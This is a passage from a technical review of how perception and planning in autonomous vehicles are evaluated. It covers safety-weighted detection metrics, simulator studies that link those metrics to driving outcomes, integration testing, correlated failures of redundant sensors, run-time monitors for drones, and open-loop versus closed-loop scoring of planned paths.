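Suppose a car ahead is stopping, and at a given moment the vehicle will be in one of two squares, the near one if it brakes or the far one if it does not. With the ground truth, the planner gives the near square a 90% probability and the far one 10%. If the detector misses the stopping car, the planner gives them 20% and 80%, so D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 1.15. If the detector instead misses a parked car off to the side, and the near square only drops from 90% to 88%, D is about 0.002.

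When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the ground truth, PKL worsened most for vehicles that were close or fast, while NDS stayed about the same whichever ones they deleted. MEGVII, then a leading detector, had its worst PKL when it detected an object that wasn't there directly in front of the autonomous vehicle. The false detection made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, and the planner expected to stop.

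They also asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to compare two versions of the same two-second scene with different detection errors and choose the more dangerous one. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with NDS 21% of the time.

This is weaker support for PKL than it sounds. The researchers chose only scenes where the two metrics disagreed, so the 79% doesn't show how often they disagree. They also created the errors artificially, with one phantom object in every frame, a 5% chance of missing each object and small errors in position, heading and size. The two versions therefore had similar amounts of error and differed mainly in where the errors were, which NDS largely ignores. Some workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task. The workers also judged what looked dangerous, since no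 vehicle drove using these detections.

PKL also depends on the quality of its planner. The planner's most likely grid square was correct 19% of the time and was on average 1.27 m from the vehicle's true position. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), a follow-up analysis of PKL on nuScenes, adds that the planner has no route to follow, so at a junction it may have no basis for choosing between left and right. It found that PKL and mAP broadly agreed overall but diverged in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. For MEGVII, mAP was 0.49 when the vehicle was stationary and 0.51 in the lowest speed band for a moving vehicle, while PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. A low PKL is reasonable for a vehicle waiting at a light, because it will probably stay where it is whatever the detector misses. However, a recording with a lot of waiting will therefore have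 a lower, and therefore better, PKL.

### Converting an error into braking or steering

A PKL of 1.15 has no physical meaning, and a different planner would give a different number. Kaul and colleagues avoid both problems by using the equations of motion to calculate False Speed Reduction (FSR) for false detections, Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) for missed objects, and Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) for both.

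For an object moving at constant speed, the required braking is:

Braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its detector reports a stationary object 40 m ahead that isn't there. The car covers 4.5 m in a reaction time of 0.3 s, which leaves 35.5 m to stop. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 15² ÷ (2 × 35.5) ≈ 3.2 m/s², about a third of the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit for emergency braking.

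FSR is the average required braking multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart. If the phantom lasts for two frames, the gap has shrunk to 32.5 m by the second frame, and the required braking has risen to 4.0 m/s². The average is 3.6 m/s² over one second, so FSR is 3.6 m/s, or about 13 km/h. Kaul and colleagues call a phantom critical if its FSR is at least 2.5 m/s.

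Despite its name and unit, FSR is better read as a penalty for strong and long-lasting phantoms than as the speed a car would lose. The recorded car never braked for the phantom, so the calculation keeps adding braking in every frame, including braking that a real car would already have finished. This is how the largest value on nuScenes reached 200 m/s, or 720 km/h.

MDR is the highest braking demand in any frame where the detector misses a real object, accounting for the object's acceleration. If the stationary object at 40 m is real and the detector misses it until it is 20 m away, the demand reaches 7.3 m/s². Kaul and colleagues classify a demand of 4 m/s² or more as critical and one above 6 m/s² as imminent.

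At the same speed, the missed car 10 m ahead would require braking at more than 20 m/s², which the formula caps at 10. The parked car 50 m away would require about 2.5 m/s². The two misses now have very different scores, but the parked car's score is still too high. The parked car is in the next lane, so the vehicle does not need to brake for it at all, but the formula only uses distance along the direction of travel.

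LEA adds the sideways dimension. It is the smallest sideways acceleration that would take the car past the object in time:

LEA = 2 × sideways distance still needed ÷ (time to collision − reaction time)²

Two cars 1.8 m wide need 2.3 m between their centres to pass with a margin of half a metre. If the missed car is 0.7 m off centre, the vehicle has to move another 1.6 m sideways. With 2.4 s left after the reaction time, LEA is 2 × 1.6 ÷ 2.4² ≈ 0.56 m/s², which is a gentle lane change. Kaul and colleagues found a similar case in nuScenes, where a detector missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for 38 frames. MDR was at the 10 m/s² cap, but LEA was about 0.5 m/s². A low LEA does not mean that the vehicle could safely have swerved, because the calculation does not include whether the neighbouring lane is free.

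Before any of these numbers are calculated, a reachability filter discards objects that could not collide with the vehicle within five seconds. For each vehicle, the filter draws an ellipse around its expected position and enlarges the ellipse over time to cover possible braking, acceleration and steering. If the two vehicles' ellipses never overlap, the filter drops the error.

With the allowed sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², each ellipse reaches about 5 m to either side after two seconds and about 26 m after five, so the filter let through 98% of the missed objects and 93% of the phantoms. Of the missed cars on nuScenes with a critical MDR, roughly 90% were not in the vehicle's path, and half were more than 20 m to the side. A stricter filter, which predicts one path per vehicle and checks whether the boxes touch, kept only 2% of the misses and 1% of the phantoms. But it can discard real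 dangers, such as a car that is about to change lanes. Neither filter uses a map, so both can include oncoming traffic that is staying in its own lane.

Kaul and colleagues report that 65% to 93% of errors fall below their criticality thresholds. The true share of harmless misses is probably higher, because the filter lets through so many harmless objects. Some results in their table also fall outside this range. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, more than 99% of one system's phantom cars were below the critical threshold (all but 312 of 56,614). The finding that most errors would require little braking seems more reliable than the exact range.

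The scores can still help a developer compare systems. The table shows the results for cars on nuScenes. Each error counts once, however many frames it lasts, and the totals are the sums of the error scores.

| System | Phantoms | Total FSR (m/s) | Misses | Total MDR (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

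AB3DMOT had fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer or required harder braking, so its total FSR was higher. On Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT's total was lower, at 5,315 m/s against CenterPoint's 12,025 m/s. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, had by far the fewest phantoms and the most misses. Part of that difference may come from the test, which used a minimum confidence of 0.1 for all three systems even though their confidence values are not on the same scale. The matching rule also affects the results, because a detection 2.1 m from the real object counts as a miss and can receive a high MDR.

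Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding errors that deserve a closer look, but state that the metrics are "not substitutes for closed-loop safety validation". The thresholds are specific to road vehicles. A boat has no brakes that could slow it at 3.2 m/s², so an error that is moderate for a car could be critical for a boat.

### Safety in a single number

Some researchers combine several measures into one safety score from 0 to 1. An early example is *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 conference paper that Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues posted online in 2025. They start with ordinary detection and tracking scores. If the system misses an object that could be involved in a collision, they multiply the result by a factor for the likely harm: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0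 for a probable death. In one frame from KITTI, the example detector finds five of nine objects with no false positives, so its precision is 100%. However, the detector's safety score is 0 because one of the objects it misses is a cyclist whom the car could hit.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, developed this into a score for both object and lane detection. They rate each object by how likely a collision is and how badly it would injure someone, then give the most important object a weight of 16, the next a weight of 4 and all others a weight of 1. They combine the object score and the lane score with a formula that favours the worse of the two:

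Combined score = 1 − (((1 − object score)⁵ + (1 − lane score)⁵) ÷ 2)^(1/5)

With an object score of 0.2 and a perfect lane score, the combined score is 0.30, where an ordinary average would give 0.60. The lower score makes sense, because good lane detection does not protect a pedestrian whom the system has missed. But choosing 5 as the exponent is a judgement about how much a good lane score may compensate for bad object detection. An exponent of 1 would give the ordinary average, and a very large one would give a score close to 0.2.

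The weights and labels involve similar judgements. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while Gamerdinger and colleagues call the same range "bad", although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries. EPSM also gives a small bonus when the system detects its own lane well but misses an object in the next lane, and gives no such bonus when no object there is missed. The miss may already have lowered the object score, so the bonus could be offsetting part of that reduction, but this is hard to tell from the final score.

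Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM in 159 simulated accident scenarios, using artificial sensor models in place of real detectors. In one scenario, the system misses a car approaching from the left. As the car gets closer, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The score responds to a dangerous miss, as intended, but the test doesn't show that vehicles with higher scores have fewer collisions. The developers also say that EPSM cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

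### Putting 16 detectors in the same car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran what they describe as the first direct test of how well detection metrics predict driving. They trained eight types of lidar detector in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, giving 16 detectors. They put each detector into the same simulated car, with the same tracker, controller and planner (a neural network called PlanT), and drove it along 36 routes of about 1.5 km through heavy traffic in six towns.

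For each detector, they recorded the number of collisions and the Driving Score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. They then calculated each detection metric's correlation with these two results across the 16 detectors. The displacement metrics are planner-centric and measure the distance in metres between the path planned from detections and the path planned from ground truth, averaged over the path or at its end.

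| Metric | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The table omits the correlations' signs, so a high value in the right-hand column means that detectors with better scores had fewer collisions. Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study. Schreier and colleagues suggest that many collisions happen when the detector misses something directly in front of the car. The same weighting lowered the correlation with Driving Score, because it favours cautious cars that complete less of their routes. Developers could therefore reasonably choose different metrics depending on whether they care more about avoiding collisions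 or completing routes.

NDS did slightly better than AP. When the researchers removed all its error terms, leaving only matching by centre distance, its correlation with Driving Score fell to 0.82. More than half of its advantage over AP in that correlation therefore came from the error terms.

AP treats all misses alike, but these results weaken that objection to using it. A detector that misses fewer objects overall will usually also miss fewer of the important ones, and over 36 routes, that was enough for AP to separate good detectors from bad ones. Calculating the metrics took about four minutes, while driving all the routes with one detector took three days.

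Surprisingly, the planner-centric metrics did worse than AP, even though they used the planner that was driving the car. Schreier and colleagues do not explain why, but the way displacement is calculated offers two likely reasons. It ignores direction, so a plan that stops 3 m early because of a phantom object scores the same as one that continues 3 m too far because of a missed cyclist. It is also averaged over every frame. On a five-minute route, being 2 m off for the one second before a crash adds less than 1 cm to the average, while a harmless 5 cm deviation throughout the route adds 5 cm.

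*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) criticises this kind of metric for a related reason. It argues that researchers should trace an error through the planning process, because the final path alone does not show the error's full effect. For example, if perception misses a car, the planner might score a dangerous lane change almost as highly as staying in lane. The vehicle still stays in lane, so displacement is zero, but in a slightly different scene the planner could choose the lane change.

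Schreier and colleagues tested displacement rather than PKL, which compares probabilities. Their result is therefore a reason to be cautious about PKL but does not directly contradict it.

The ranking of the metrics is also uncertain because it rests on 16 data points. If the detectors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with Driving Score would run from about 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS and from 0.47 to 0.92 for average displacement. The detectors are not fully independent, since each type appears twice. The small gap between NDS and AP could easily be due to chance. The gap between the AP-based metrics and displacement is larger for collisions and more likely to be real.

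Other features of the experiment probably made the correlations higher than they would be in practice. The simulator gave the car its lane and the colour of the traffic lights, so the car could not fail by misreading a red light or a lane marking. In a complete vehicle, such failures would affect the driving results without affecting the detection score. The researchers also calculated each detector's metrics from its own test drives, so the scored scenes included the ones in which it crashed. A benchmark like nuScenes instead uses recordings of drives in which the detector played no part.

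Schreier and colleagues used only one planner in one simulator, a limitation they acknowledge. Another planner might tolerate brief misses but react badly to errors in speed, which could change how the metrics rank.

### Evidence since the 16-detector test

There appears to be no direct replication with other planners or with real vehicles. Later comparisons between scores on recorded data and closed-loop driving have mostly covered other outputs. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines scores for planned paths. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) studied models that drive directly from sensor data and found an even weaker relationship between recorded and closed-loop results than earlier studies had reported. The high correlations for lidar detectors should not be assumed to hold for such models.

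Individual failures can also occur at very high scores, even when the correlation across detectors is strong. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such failures in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, using two planners in five CARLA scenarios. They first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. Then they hid one vehicle from the planner, shortened the hidden period as far as they could while still causing a collision, and made random changes that raised the detection score without preventing the collision.

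Sadeghi and colleagues found failures in all five scenarios, with NDS between 0.78 and 0.98. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 cm were enough to cause a crash at an NDS of 0.98. Most of the failures had a higher NDS than 99% of the results on ordinary nuScenes scenes from BEVFusion, the detector whose errors the study imitated. Small random changes to the errors often removed the collision, so each failure needed a fairly specific combination of errors. The researchers could not calculate how often such combinations would occur on the road, but their result shows that no NDS threshold in this range guarantees that the planner will drive safely.

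A newer approach uses the planner to decide where perception needs to be accurate. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) start with a quick, low-resolution detection. They then insert hypothetical objects at many positions and check whether each one would change the braking decision. The system re-examines the image at higher resolution only where an object would change that decision and around the detections the current decision depends on.

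Their results show again that averages can hide the important cases, even when the score measures the braking decision itself. Most frames in nuScenes require no braking. Across all frames, a detector using images 512 pixels wide led to the same decision as one using 960 pixels 97.7% of the time. Agreement fell to 74.5% in frames that required braking and where the initial 320-pixel detection had missed the most important object.

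Pham and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, with one braking controller on 155 routes, three times each. Increasing the image width from 320 to 960 pixels reduced the number of times the car failed to brake when it should have from 0.44 to 0.33 per run. Unnecessary hard braking fell only slightly, from 4.25 to 3.97 times per run. Their selective method reduced these figures to 0.28 and 3.07 while processing about a fifth as many pixels as the 960-pixel detector. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of runs with the selective method and 1.1% with the 960-pixel detector. These percentages represent about two and five of the 465 runs, too few to tell whether the methods differ.

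## Testing how learned components are integrated into the vehicle

The experiment that put 16 detectors into one simulated car tested perception together with a planner, but left out most of the vehicle. A real car also has a computer that can process data too slowly, sensors that can shift on their mounts, and brakes that take time to respond. Integration tests check whether the components still work when engineers connect them to each other and to this hardware.

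### From a model to the whole vehicle

These are closed-loop tests, in which engineers usually add the real parts in stages and simulate whatever is still missing.

| Stage | What is real | Faults that tend to appear first |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing yet: a design model controls a simulated vehicle | Unstable control, wrong decision rules |
| Software in the loop | The vehicle's code, on an ordinary computer | Mismatched units or coordinates, unexpected inputs from another component |
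| Hardware in the loop | The code and the computer that the vehicle will carry | Late or lost data, overload, rounding differences |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole vehicle, on a track or test bench, with simulated traffic | Slow brakes, vibration, calibration drift |

A component that passes its own tests can still fail when another component sends it inputs its developers didn't expect. Suppose a planner's developers tested it with perfect object lists, in which every car keeps its identity and speed. The real tracker loses a car for half a second, then reports it as a new object with a speed of zero. Until the speed estimate recovers, the planner treats moving traffic as a stationary obstacle. Tracking failures have been fatal on the road. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) cites the Uber test car that killed a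 pedestrian pushing a bicycle in 2018.

Software-in-the-loop tests can hide delays, because the simulator can wait for the code to finish each step. A perception system that needs 300 ms per frame then does as well as one that needs 50 ms. When the code runs on the vehicle's real computer and the simulator runs in real time, the extra 250 ms means a car at 15 m/s travels another 3.75 m before it starts to brake. Testers should record the slowest frames as well as the average, since a crowded street can take longer to process than an empty one.

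Small timing and alignment errors also matter when a system combines sensors. If the camera image is 100 ms older than the lidar scan, a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s appears in two places half a metre apart. If vibration or heat turns the camera by one degree, an object 50 m away appears to shift sideways by about 87 cm, roughly half the width of a car.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, released a toolkit for adding faults to data from the sensors a vehicle uses to observe its surroundings. It has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. A tester can insert a fault for a limited run of frames and gets a label for every frame, so they can check whether a monitor detected the fault. The paper's examples show what the faults look like in recorded data but do not measure how well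 any perception system performs under them. The routines imitate the symptoms of faults, so testing with them does not show how often the faults occur in service.

Drone developers work through similar stages. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open-source autopilot PX4 supports both software- and hardware-in-the-loop simulation, and cites a drone testing method that combines real and simulated sensor data.

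### Simulating the mistakes instead of the sensors

Generating realistic camera images and lidar scans takes a lot of computing, and a detector may make different mistakes on artificial data than on real data. A perception error model replaces both the sensors and the detector. It takes the simulator's list of true object positions, removes some objects, shifts others and passes the result to the planner.

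Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built a model of this kind for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They replayed the nuScenes scenes through Apollo's perception system and compared its output with the labels. They then grouped the objects by distance, direction and how much of each object was visible. For each group they estimated seven numbers:

- the probability of detecting an object that Apollo detected at the previous step, and the probability of detecting one that it missed
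- the average error and the spread of errors in distance and in direction, and the correlation between the two errors

Groups with few examples borrowed information from neighbouring ones.

Using separate detection probabilities after a detection and after a miss lets misses persist from one frame to the next. Say a detector misses an object 1.1% of the time after a detection, but 90% of the time after a miss. It then misses the object in about 10% of all frames, and the average gap lasts ten frames, or one second at 10 frames per second. A simpler model that gave every frame an independent 10% chance of a miss would have the same detection rate, but its average gap would last only 1.1 frames, and a one-second gap would almost never occur. A planner that fails after a one-second gap could therefore pass almost every test with independent errors.

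Piazzoni and colleagues still treat some errors as independent. Apart from an average offset for each group, their model draws a new position error at every step, although a camera that overestimates a car's distance will often do so for several frames in a row. The model also generates misses separately for each object and doesn't include weather, so it can't simulate a bank of fog hiding several objects at once.

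Once engineers have fitted such a model, they can run thousands of tests with little computing power and change one kind of error at a time. For example, they could double the length of the gaps without changing the detection rate. Piazzoni and colleagues used theirs to compare three sensor setups: a front camera, lidar, and camera, lidar and radar combined. They ran each setup 500 times in each of three simulated scenarios.

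With the camera alone, the car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. It came that close to an obstacle in 61.6% of runs with a slower car ahead, and in 59.0% of runs with both the slower car and the pedestrian. With lidar or the combined sensors, it never came that close. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem, because the camera setup detected the jaywalker about as often as the others did. Its position errors, however, were so large that the planner did not identify the coming collision.

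The matching rule may have exaggerated this result. Piazzoni and colleagues counted a detection as a match if it was within 10 m of the real object, while the loosest nuScenes threshold is 4 m. Some detections with very large position errors would therefore count as misses in other tests. The model also produces no false positives, so it cannot be used to test whether the car would brake for objects that aren't there.

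A perception error model is only valid if the vehicle behaves with it as it would with the real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that properly validating a model fitted to real data would require physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier, but they consider it less effective.

### When redundant sensors fail together

A camera and a lidar are redundant if either can detect a pedestrian and make the car brake without the other. If each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million:

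0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray, while the others remain independent:

Joint miss rate = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about 5 in 100,000, or some fifty times worse. The common cause accounts for 98% of these joint misses, so a third channel would barely help if spray affected it too.

Channels can also fail together without any shared fault, because some objects are harder to detect. In a hypothetical example, half of all pedestrians are in plain view, and neither channel misses any of them. The other half are partly hidden, and each channel independently misses 20% of them. Each channel misses 10% overall, so an engineer who assumed independence would expect a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual rate is half of 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. Something similar probably happens on real roads,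 since Piazzoni and colleagues found that detection rates generally fell for partly hidden objects with all three sensor setups.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured how often neural networks made mistakes on the same images, using small academic datasets of handwritten characters and everyday objects. Even networks with different training data, designs and starting values had an error correlation close to 0.60. If two perception channels each missed 10 objects in 10,000 and their errors had that correlation, both would miss the same object about 6 times in 10,000, so the second channel would prevent only about 40% of the first channel's misses.

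Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving them different views of the same three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not achieve the benefit of full independence. The 0.60 figure is relevant to a developer who runs two networks on the same camera image and calls them redundant, but it should not be applied to a camera and a lidar, which measure different physical quantities.

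The way a system combines its sensors can also remove redundancy. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that camera, radar and lidar are not independent when a system fuses them into one channel, even if their fields of view overlap. Mud on the camera lens could then degrade the entire output. Results from *PEM* support this. In front of the car, the detection rate of the camera and lidar combined fell faster with distance than that of the camera alone. Adding lidar could not have lowered the detection rate if either sensor had been able to report an object on its own.

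None of these results shows how often lidar or radar misses the objects that a camera misses in real traffic, and the arithmetic depends on that rate. Researchers could estimate it by running each channel separately on the same recordings and counting the objects that both miss. Piazzoni and colleagues ran camera and lidar setups on the same scenes but report separate detection rates, not a joint count. A joint count would also have to include objects without any lidar or radar signal, which nuScenes scoring leaves out.

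Gottschalk and colleagues show why developers would like to assume that channels miss objects independently. Supporting a joint miss rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million independent cases without a joint miss. If the channels are independent, about 3,700 cases per channel without a miss are enough. But these cases cannot show whether the channels tend to miss the same objects, so testers need other evidence of independence.

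### Monitors and fallback control

A run-time monitor has to detect failures while the vehicle is moving, when there is no ground truth to compare with. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describe several kinds of monitor. Some learn from past failures. One of these predicts a small drone's navigation failures from its camera images and the apparent motion in them. Others check for inconsistencies, for instance when an object disappears between frames or appears in only one of two camera views. A third kind uses the perception network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

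These methods have different weaknesses. A monitor trained on past failures may not recognise a new kind. Consistency checks fail when all the outputs contain the same error, and Yatbaz and colleagues note that these checks need enough correct outputs to expose the wrong ones. Uncertainty estimates can fail on unfamiliar scenes, where neural networks often make mistakes with high confidence.

When the monitor trips, the vehicle needs a safe response. A fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically can take over from the learned one. It might only keep a car in its lane while braking, or make a drone hover and then land. The vehicle can also hand control to a person, provided that person has time to react.

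The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The car covers 7.5 m during the delay and 22.5 m while braking, so it needs 30 m to stop. If the monitor switches 25 m from an obstacle, the car will hit it even if the fallback works as designed. A proof that the fallback works also depends on assumptions about its inputs. If the fallback uses the same faulty camera as the main system, both can fail together.

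Testers score a monitor by its missed alarms, false alarms and warning time. A missed alarm is a failure without a warning, and a warning that comes too late for the fallback to act should also count as missed. Setting the alarm threshold means trading missed alarms against false ones, much like setting a detector's confidence threshold. Unnecessary stops also carry risks, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

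### Erratic and unsafe flight in PX4 drones

Khatiri and colleagues tested a monitor on PX4-Avoidance, a module that uses a forward-facing stereo camera to guide drones around obstacles. The module appears to use conventional planning, so the learned component in this study is the monitor.

A search program placed two box-shaped obstacles where the drone would struggle to find a path. The researchers simulated each layout nine or ten times, because the same layout can produce different flights. They labelled 731 of the more than 5,000 flights by hand. Three researchers voted on whether each flight was safe and whether the drone moved erratically, which they call "uncertain". They labelled a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or flew 1 to 3 m from one on a path with a high risk of collision.

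The monitor uses only the headings that the avoidance module sends to the autopilot. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct them. Khatiri and colleagues trained it on 17,191 five-second windows from periods when the drone was well clear of obstacles. The autoencoder reconstructs ordinary heading changes accurately but makes larger errors on erratic ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the average error over four overlapping windows exceeds a threshold.

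The table shows how well these alarms predicted unsafe flight. The false alarm rates follow from the study's counts.

| | New obstacle layouts | Layouts from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights that were also erratic | 64% | 89% |
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 52% | 87% |
| Flights with an alarm that were unsafe | 43% | 74% |
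| Safe flights with an alarm | 10% | 10% |
| Average warning time | 50 s | 42 s |

The monitor detected 84% of the erratic flights in the new layouts and 93% in the earlier ones. But some unsafe flights were smooth, so even a perfect detector of erratic movement would have missed 36% of the unsafe flights in the new layouts and 11% in the earlier ones.

As with the unfamiliar objects in *DriveOSS*, most alarms would be false if failures were rare. If 1 flight in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates for the earlier layouts stayed the same, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. Ordinary flights probably involve fewer awkward obstacles and so fewer false alarms, but the study cannot show how many fewer. False alarms matter for remote supervision because one pilot may oversee many drones; Khatiri and colleagues cite an approval for up to 20 at a test site.

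The warning time averaged more than 40 seconds, but the drone was only about 3.5 m from an obstacle when the first alarm came. In one of the study's examples, it then hovered and turned in a small area for several minutes. A drone flying straight at the obstacle from that distance at 2 m/s would reach it in less than two seconds. Each alarm is based on four windows covering 12.5 seconds, so a sudden failure could be over before the average error rises far enough to trigger an alarm. An engineer would need the shortest warning times as well as the average to judge whether a fallback could act in time.

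The labels may also make the link between erratic and unsafe flight look stronger than it is. The same people judged both from plots of the complete flight, so they could see a crash while deciding whether the earlier movements were erratic. The 189 flights in new layouts come from only 21 layouts, so the percentages are less certain than they look. All the flights were simulated, without wind or moving obstacles. Khatiri and colleagues did not connect the alarm to a fallback controller, so the study does not show how many collisions it would prevent.

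### Modular and end-to-end systems

Much of this testing is easier with a modular system. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) covers only modular designs, partly because each component has a clear responsibility. Yatbaz and colleagues also exclude end-to-end systems from their review of perception monitors.

Testers can run an end-to-end system through every in-the-loop stage and add faults to its sensor data, but they cannot use an ordinary perception error model because the planner receives no separate object list to alter. Some end-to-end networks output such a list, but changing it may have no effect if the network computes the path from other internal signals. Testers therefore need recorded or simulated sensor data, and for a closed-loop test the simulator must generate new images as the vehicle moves.

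Modular and end-to-end systems differ less in how well they can be monitored. A monitor can check an end-to-end network's inputs, internal signals or outputs. One that uses only outputs, like the PX4 monitor, does not depend on how the system works inside. Rahman and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which one measure of uncertainty was a promising indicator that an end-to-end driving system was about to crash.

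With a modular system, engineers can also estimate how much each component contributes to crash risk. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a car that meets hazards at different speeds, at junctions and on the roads between them. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the car changes between these situations, then varied the failure rates of perception and of the driving policy, which includes the planner and its safety monitor.

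When perception initially missed 1 hazard in 1,000 and the driving policy was otherwise perfect, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. With perfect perception and a driving policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability was 1.2%. Popov and colleagues describe the second result as two orders of magnitude worse, although these figures differ by a factor of 12. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy.

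That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The perception figure is a probability per hazard, while the policy figure is a rate over time, so they are not directly comparable. The perception test was also based on the assumptions that the car would eventually detect every overlooked hazard and could not crash before then, which makes perception failures look less dangerous. The method would be more useful to a developer who had measured both failure rates for a particular vehicle. An end-to-end system would have only one combined failure rate, so the same calculation could not show which part of the driving task to improve.

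## Planned paths scored on recordings and in simulation

Most modular and end-to-end systems output a planned path, so researchers can compare them by scoring their paths, either on recordings (open-loop) or in a simulator (closed-loop). Closed-loop tests take hours per system and their results vary from run to run, so developers want to know whether a quick open-loop score predicts how a planner drives.

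### Distance from the human driver's path

The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, which compares the planned path with the one the human driver took. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions at the same moments, and final displacement error is the distance at the end of the path.

Displacement error treats the driver's path as the only correct one. Suppose a recorded driver overtakes a cyclist at 10 m/s, leaving a gap of 1 m, and a planner outputs eight positions over the next 4 seconds. One plan follows the driver's path but runs 1.1 m closer to the cyclist, so it causes a collision. Its average displacement error (ADE) is 1.1 m. Another plan stays safely behind the cyclist at 5 m/s. It falls a further 2.5 m behind the driver at each position, so its ADE is about 11 m.

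Errors also can't accumulate, because each new test frame starts from where the human driver was. If a planner drifts 5 cm to the left every second, a 4-second plan is never more than 20 cm off. A car that followed this planner for 20 seconds would be a metre off, which in many lanes puts a wheel over the line. Guan and colleagues give this as one reason why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree, since a recording contains only situations that the human driver got into.

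The best-known example of displacement error's weakness as a metric is AD-MLP, a small neural network that matched the best displacement errors of its time on nuScenes without camera or lidar data. Its only inputs were measurements of the car's own motion, such as speed and acceleration. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of the same name, explains that this was possible because about 75% of nuScenes scenarios involve simple straight driving, where carrying on as before is nearly always right. Most planners tested on nuScenes also received a left, right or straight command derived from the end of the human driver's path, which revealed part of the path they were supposed to predict.

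### Scoring collisions and progress

The NAVSIM benchmark replaces the comparison with a short simulation. The planner receives up to 1.5 seconds of real sensor data and outputs a path for the next 4 seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along that path, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner cannot revise its path on the way. The result is the PDM Score (PDMS):

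PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) ÷ 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. The scorer ignores some collisions that are not the car's fault, such as those that happen while it is standing still.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any step, the car would soon hit something by keeping its current speed and heading.
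- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress along the route, divided by an estimate of how far it could safely have gone. The estimate comes from a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed.

If progress is 0.8 and every other term is perfect, PDMS is (5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.917. If the same plan causes an at-fault collision with another vehicle, PDMS is 0. A car that stays still when it could safely have driven on still gets 7 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.58.

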